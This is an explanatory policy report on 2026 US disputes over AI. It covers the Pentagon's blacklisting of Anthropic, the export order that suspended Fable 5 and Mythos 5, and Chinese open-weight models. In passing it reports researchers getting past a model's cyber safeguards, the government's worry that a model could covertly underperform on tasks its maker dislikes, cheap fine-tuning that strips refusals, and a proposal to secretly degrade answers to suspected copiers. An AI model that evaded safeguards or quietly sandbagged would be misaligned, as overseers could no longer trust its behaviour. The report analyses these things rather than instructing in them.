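- A few days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude off all its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to all defence contracts.

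A company that made aircraft parts for the air force and used Claude only to answer emails from airline customers would have had to stop using it under Hegseth's post, but not under the letter. The third instruction was unclear on this point. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis with no clear guidance". Meanwhile, Anthropic had to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, including during the war with Iran, where American forces were using Claude.

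### The August ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions within weeks and struck most of them down on 27 August.

By then the government had given up its main technical claim and accepted that Anthropic had no backdoor into models it had delivered, and that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down from outside. To update it, Anthropic has to deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test first.

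The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted, because it might secretly train its values into a future model. Lin was not persuaded, partly because officials had worked under the same restrictions for two years. In April, after designating the company, they had also begun discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. National security, she wrote, "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Hegseth had also denied the company a hearing, and he had no legal power to forbid contractors from doing any business with it.

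She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought Lin had undervalued the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that courts should review claims about national security and that a company may criticise the government, but he objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

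### The appeals ruling of September

The case under the 2018 law went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend that designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran thus helped the government in court, although the dispute had begun months before the war.

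In June the department reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. When Anthropic told the court about its win in California, the government replied that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

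On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the department's systems was a security risk under the 2018 law. The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms rather than from its speech, as Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports.

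Katsas had explained part of his thinking at the hearing in May, when he said it hardly mattered whether the current version of Claude was safe because within three months AI would be "totally different from the AI of today" (quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). This counters Lin's point that a delivered model cannot change. If the military always wants the newest model, its supplier gets a new chance to influence it with every release. Hegseth's 30-day rule increases that dependence on the supplier and leaves less time for tests that might reveal a problem.

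Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. Fifteen groups filed outside briefs supporting Anthropic, among them former military leaders and employees of OpenAI and Google, while only Thayer filed one supporting the government. The imbalance is some evidence of opinion among lawyers and technologists, but it has no bearing on what the 2018 law means.

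In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the D.C. Circuit majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less sure what might count as a risk.

### Where the case stands

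On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nothing suggests hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

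Both decisions remain in effect for now. Lin's decision covers Trump's order to the civilian agencies, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2011 law. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in place, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on those systems.

Anthropic might not regain the Pentagon's business even with a final victory. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported a senior official's statement in September that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already left Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Anthropic was more worried about its other customers. By March, more than a hundred businesses had asked it about the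 designation, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the restrictions stood.

### Veto or punishment?

The government's best argument is that officials accountable to the public should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can limit what the armed forces do, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Someone also has to decide what a contract's ban on "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare" covers. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Even if the company always agreed, an officer under attack should not have to wait for an answer. And if every supplier set its own conditions, commanders would have to remember which operations each model could be used for.

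A buyer also has reason to worry about a supplier with strong moral views. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, and nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. If a model were slightly less helpful with tasks its maker disliked, this would be hard to detect. The government has no evidence that Anthropic made Claude behave this way or planned to, but a cautious buyer could choose another supplier without proof.

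Anthropic replies that the Pentagon could have gone elsewhere, and Amodei had offered several times to help it change suppliers. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that the military could simply not buy Claude, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Calling a supplier a security risk, rather than just turning down its terms, can frighten away its other customers. Congress passed the older law after foreign spies had infected classified networks through a USB drive. Lawfare argues that the law was meant for covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

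Punishing a company for its terms could also make the military less safe. A model's maker often knows the model's weaknesses best. If the company risks losing most of its business by saying its model is not ready for a certain weapon, it and its competitors have a strong reason to keep quiet.

These arguments conflict less than the two sides suggest. The first shows that the Pentagon should be free to refuse Anthropic's conditions, and the second shows that it should not punish the company for proposing them. The Pentagon could have acted consistently with both by ending the contract. The designation also depends on the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, for which there is little evidence. The D.C. Circuit's majority decided that the 2018 law gives the defence secretary a great deal of room to judge such a risk, so it did not have to find sabotage likely.

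### Do race arguments lower safety standards?

Defence systems have to meet risk thresholds, the levels of danger that a society has agreed to tolerate from a technology. Nuclear engineers developed these thresholds during the Cold War, but nobody has agreed on equivalent ones for AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have filled this gap by appealing to an arms race and to speculative catastrophes, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer terms. They say that military AI is adopted faster and is less safe as a result, which harms the country it was supposed to protect.

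The January memorandum fits much of this closely. Hegseth says there is a race and "therefore speed wins", and concludes that the military must accept more risk. He lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. The passage neither defines "alignment", its only safety term, nor gives a way to measure it, so no test could show that a model's alignment was too imperfect for the model to be used.

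The memorandum shows only what Hegseth asked for, though. Judging whether standards fell in practice would require knowing which requirements the Barrier Removal Board waived and how the affected systems then performed. The tests required by law also remain in place, at least for major weapons.

The dispute with Anthropic fits the theory less well. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame the companies, but here a company wanted a stricter limit than its customer and lost the contract. They could answer that the limit was narrow. Anthropic allowed Claude to help with targeting in Iran, where people made the final decisions, without showing that Claude met the standards the military applies to other equipment.

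The Pentagon's arguments are better evidence for their theory. Michael called Claude an unacceptable risk because its workings are opaque and it might contain hidden biases. The government later conceded that other models are just as opaque. If opacity makes Claude too dangerous, the Pentagon should also worry about the models replacing it, which Hegseth wants in use within 30 days of release.

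## The June 2026 order closing two American models to foreigners

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department had controlled exports of AI chips for years but had never restricted who could use a model. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

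Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and law firms' summaries of the Commerce Department's letters give most of the following sequence:

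| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
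| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### A review that companies could decline

In the executive order, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with rules, and says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

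Trump gave his agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The order says that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy forum, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and predicted that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

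Anthropic released its models a week later, before the agencies had finished designing the scheme. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had given the government a preview anyway.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The ban applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

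Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Most export rules are published and apply to every exporter, but these letters let officials act within hours, without announcing a general rule or asking for comments. Nvidia received such letters about its chips in 2025.

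The letter cited two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

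Mayer Brown found weaknesses in the letter's reasoning and reach. People use Fable 5 over the internet, while the model itself stays on the provider's computers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

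Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality. An account can show who pays and roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. The order barred a French student in Boston but not an American tourist in Paris. Business customers also buy access for whole teams, so Anthropic would have needed information about people it had never dealt with. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider nationality controls. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

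### What the government feared

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company told senior officials that users could access the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic says the letter itself contained no specific account of the danger.

Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. Amazon reported that Fable 5 had identified several flaws and written a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same flaws, and many of them found the flaws too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the directive denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company was already offering them.

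Anthropic had an interest in that result. But government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government had a stronger case for acting than these later findings suggest. Anthropic reviewed the evidence over the following two weeks, so officials could not have known its conclusions on 12 June. They knew that researchers had got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skill, but they could not tell in an afternoon how much those researchers had unlocked. Unlike a successful attack on a power grid, a loss of access caused by a false alarm can be reversed. Even the Center for American Progress (CAP), a liberal think tank highly critical of the administration, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may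 have been legitimate.

That argument supports a short pause for everyone, but it does not explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could misuse the model just as easily. The government probably used export law because it was the fastest tool available, and export law deals with what foreigners receive.

### Who lost access

The shutdown affected people the government had just promised to help. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told officials to make advanced AI tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. Ten days later, the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks.

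On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the other model, therefore became available again first, probably because officials could vet its few users by name. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when the controls ended on 30 June.

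Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal powers and had hurt the company's business. The controls ended six days after the press reported the suit on 24 June, so a court had little left to block.

Anthropic chose to negotiate. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and says this stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which still hinders customers and security researchers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious failures of its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a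 two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating than by suing. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it got its models back in under three weeks, while its lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation were still unresolved after more than eight months. But an order of doubtful legality can then achieve its purpose, because a company losing business every day may not be able to wait for a court to rule.

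### Keeping AI from adversaries and selling it abroad

The June directive prioritized keeping dangerous abilities from adversaries over the administration's other aim of having the world run on American AI. It restricted a Canadian lawyer in the same way as a Chinese intelligence officer, although the department that issued it had been opening the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 chips since January.

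Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a geopolitical analysis company, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. A shutdown of under three weeks may not have driven many customers away by itself, and the lasting damage is more likely to be to trust. HSF Kramer now advises international businesses to plan for suddenly losing access to American models they depend on. Israeli officials were discussing a domestic model by August for the same reason.

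The two aims would conflict less if officials restricted only abilities that an adversary could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed a scale that would help them judge this. It scores a method of bypassing safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's tests, the method in the June case would have scored low on the first measure. The company drafted the scale after the shutdown with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All of them would benefit from a high threshold for government action, so the government would need to do its own scoring.

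### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After the company showed the government what the model could do, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media. The company described the limited release as a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

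OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its newest products for two weeks. CAP argues that the threat of the same treatment has created a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank more sympathetic to the administration, reaches the same conclusion. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

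The 12-day delay was short, and a government might reasonably want that long to examine a powerful model. But companies could not know in advance which models officials would hold back, for how long, or what would satisfy them. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules as a burden on innovation, yet his officials were asking a company to delay a launch.

### The review scheme after the summer

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. The second question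 matters to allies, which may want to test American models themselves.

Companies continued to stagger their releases. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that at first only trusted testers would get its strongest features, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala).

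As of early December, the government does not appear to have used export controls on a model again. BIS's November rule on remote access covers chips in foreign data centres, not models. But "is informed" letters go to individual companies, so the government may have sent others that nobody announced.

### The cryptography statement of December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", according to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

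They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). Both companies had been several years away from switching their own systems to those standards, but they moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week before the statement. On 2 December the NSA called for the switch to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. One US official tried to reassure the public, saying, "People don't need to hoard food."

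Competition with other countries was part of the companies' reasoning, though they named no rival state. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If she is right, withholding the methods only delays others from finding the weaknesses. The announcement may even shorten that delay, because other laboratories now know there are weaknesses to find.

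### When secrecy protects people

Withholding the December methods probably protects people. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations cannot simply repair their existing systems and must move to different algorithms, which takes months or years. During that time the details would be very useful to attackers, and defenders don't need them to start moving to the new standards.

Outsiders cannot judge how urgent the move is. A bank that knew which algorithms were weak could replace those first. Independent researchers have to take the companies' and the US government's word that the weaknesses are real.

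Anthropic was more open about some other discoveries. In July it published attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says neither attack affected systems in use, so publication put nobody in danger. In late November the company announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, and independent cryptographers were able to say it was not practical.

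Publication also lets other people find mistakes. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof of it, human experts must still confirm that the proof is about the right claim.

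The government had less reason for secrecy in June. Amazon's technique had to stay private until Anthropic fixed the problem, but the government could have explained why it thought it could regulate remote access, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, without helping a hacker. Leaving the details of the danger out of the letter probably also made it harder for Anthropic to respond.

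If the government published the hacking tests used in its review framework, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether the review applies to them.

CAP also worries that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard for anyone outside the government to find out while the rules for choosing trusted partners are secret.

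## Chinese open-weight models and the American response

The Commerce Department could cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. No government can do that with the leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Many American companies now use these models. Two House committees fear a repeat of the American experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer whose equipment Congress later paid to remove.

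### Why Chinese companies give their models away

A company that keeps its model private has to run it for every customer. That takes many chips, and American export controls make the best ones scarce in China. Demand for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, soon pushed the company's processors to the limit, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, customers can run it on their own computers or on ones rented from a cloud company.

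Publishing model weights also lets Chinese developers reach customers who would not send their data to China. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service but told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)).

The Chinese government encourages this. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the developers' choice of path to both industry constraints and government policy. The developers hope to earn money eventually, and some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

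Publishing weights is irreversible. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban customers, add filters or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer loses all these options once people have copies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut one Chinese model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

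### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.3

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through problems before answering. According to Just Security, many people called it a "Sputnik moment" for American AI, after the Soviet satellite of 1957. R1 came close to the best American models, and reports put DeepSeek's training cost at only $5.6 million. By October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

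Government testers have tried to measure how far Chinese open-weight models are behind American ones. They find the earliest American model that performed about as well and count the months between the two releases. The UK institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks and had it attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, also measured general ability.

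| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, general ability | The frontier as a whole | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
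| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The UK institute put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used few simulated networks. The Chinese models were also cheaper. A long run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

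These comparisons used American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump in hacking skill. Kimi K3 did not match that jump in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On another test of 41 tasks, it never took full control of a target, while the American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

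Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came closer with GLM-5.3 in August. According to Baptista and Chen, the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 per cent. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent to Mythos 5's 78. A model that is a few months behind overall can therefore lead in one skill and be much further behind in another.

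Even a short lead is valuable, at least to defenders who have access to the leading model, because they can repair their systems before similar abilities become available to everyone.

### The copying allegations

American officials say Chinese developers caught up partly through distillation. A developer might, for example, send Claude a hundred thousand programming problems, save the worked solutions and train its own model on them. The technique is common and often legitimate. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. But American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing products.

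In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so the activity on many of them could have looked like a busy programmer's normal use.

The government's own accusations followed. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, described "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's three. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives details:

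- DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. The agencies added that its famous $5.6 million excluded the cost of data it obtained this way.
- Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.
- Operators hid their traffic behind resellers and proxy services, and switched routes automatically when a company blocked one.

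None of the six companies answered requests for comment, but the Chinese embassy in Washington has replied on their behalf. It called the April accusation "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported, and in September a spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not say that it had ordered them.

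Accounts differ on how much of China's progress comes from copying. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). Helen Toner, who leads the think tank CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, had argued in April that it was probably not even the main factor in that progress (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She pointed out that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model, though it can shorten some stages of training, mainly by supplying data. A developer still needs chips, methods and skilled engineers, and she described China's engineers as genuinely innovative.

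The agencies had five more months of evidence than Toner and access to intelligence she lacked, so they may know more about the scale of copying. But her argument about what copying can do still holds. Distillation better explains how a developer follows behind a leader than how it catches up. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking skill partly by having it practise in controlled environments, and Mythos 5 was hard to copy because Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations.

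The agencies also say Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for its Kimi series. But Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so it could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

The law also does not clearly support calling distillation theft. Toner describes it as a breach of contract that might in some cases count as taking trade secrets. The American companies themselves face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the companies trained models on their work without permission.

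The practice would be hard to stop. The agencies suggest that companies secretly give suspected copiers slightly worse answers, but this would also harm customers who were wrongly suspected. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories much.

### The House report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The chairmen had begun their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and extended it to the delivery company DoorDash in July. Their staff collected documents, internal evaluations and written answers from the three companies, heard from federal agencies and AI developers, and received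 classified briefings. Some of the evidence is in a secret annex.

The chairmen had already decided part of this by April, when they told Airbnb that companies using Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the inquiry.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant, which includes customised Qwen models, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. The House chairmen do not appear to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the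 law.

Each of their five findings combines evidence with a judgement that goes beyond it.

| Finding | Main evidence | What the chairmen infer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans use Chinese open-weight models widely, and this is hard to track | Records from three companies; 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over a year | That other companies rely on them in similar ways |
| Low cost, customisation and good performance attract users, and America has no competitive alternative | Companies' explanations; a ranking with the best American open-weight model in tenth place, behind six Chinese ones | That a better American model would win these users back |
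| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models | The September advisory | How much of the progress copying explains |
| Publishing weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence | State Council policy, state researchers' writings, public subsidies | That companies publish mainly to serve this strategy |
| The risks are growing | Tests of hacking skill and removable safeguards; research on insecure code | That ordinary business use is becoming dangerous |

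The fourth inference is plausible but hard to prove. Researchers at a Chinese state academy wrote about combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But a company short of chips and foreign customers would have good reason to publish its weights even if the government had no such plan.

For the fifth finding, the chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This matters much more for a programming tool such as Cursor than for software that summarises calls about holiday rentals. The result also doesn't show intent, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could have unplanned side effects.

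Procurement records show that the Chinese army wanted servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen models for a command system, and people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The records show that the army is interested in models anyone can download. The visits suggest a closer relationship with Z.ai, but what the visitors discussed is not public.

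### Is it Huawei again?

The chairmen argue mainly by comparison with Chinese telecom equipment and drones. In 2012 a House committee warned about equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

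The comparison with Huawei fits the way Chinese models spread. Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap", and the chairmen accept that companies choose Chinese models for sound commercial reasons. The comparison also fits the problem of detection, though AI may be harder to detect. An inspector can see a Huawei radio on a mast, but a company can modify a model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

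The comparison with phone equipment works less well for removal, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on masts. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Phone equipment also depends on its manufacturer for updates and repairs, which gives the manufacturer continuing access or leverage. A downloaded model keeps working without any contact with its developer, and Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer.

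Companies that build on Chinese open-weight models still depend on the developers for future versions. If a company has built its products around Qwen and Alibaba stops publishing new weights, the company's existing model will still run but will fall behind. This would hurt the company commercially, but it gives Beijing much less power than the ability to shut down a phone network would.

### What American law allows

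As of early December 2026, a private American company can generally download, modify and run a Chinese open-weight model without telling anyone. Reuters reported in November that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies over these models. Some federal restrictions cover the government's own use of them, and the chairmen want to extend those restrictions to contractors and critical infrastructure. The existing restrictions evidently leave gaps, since a federal website was using Qwen to help people search proposed regulations.

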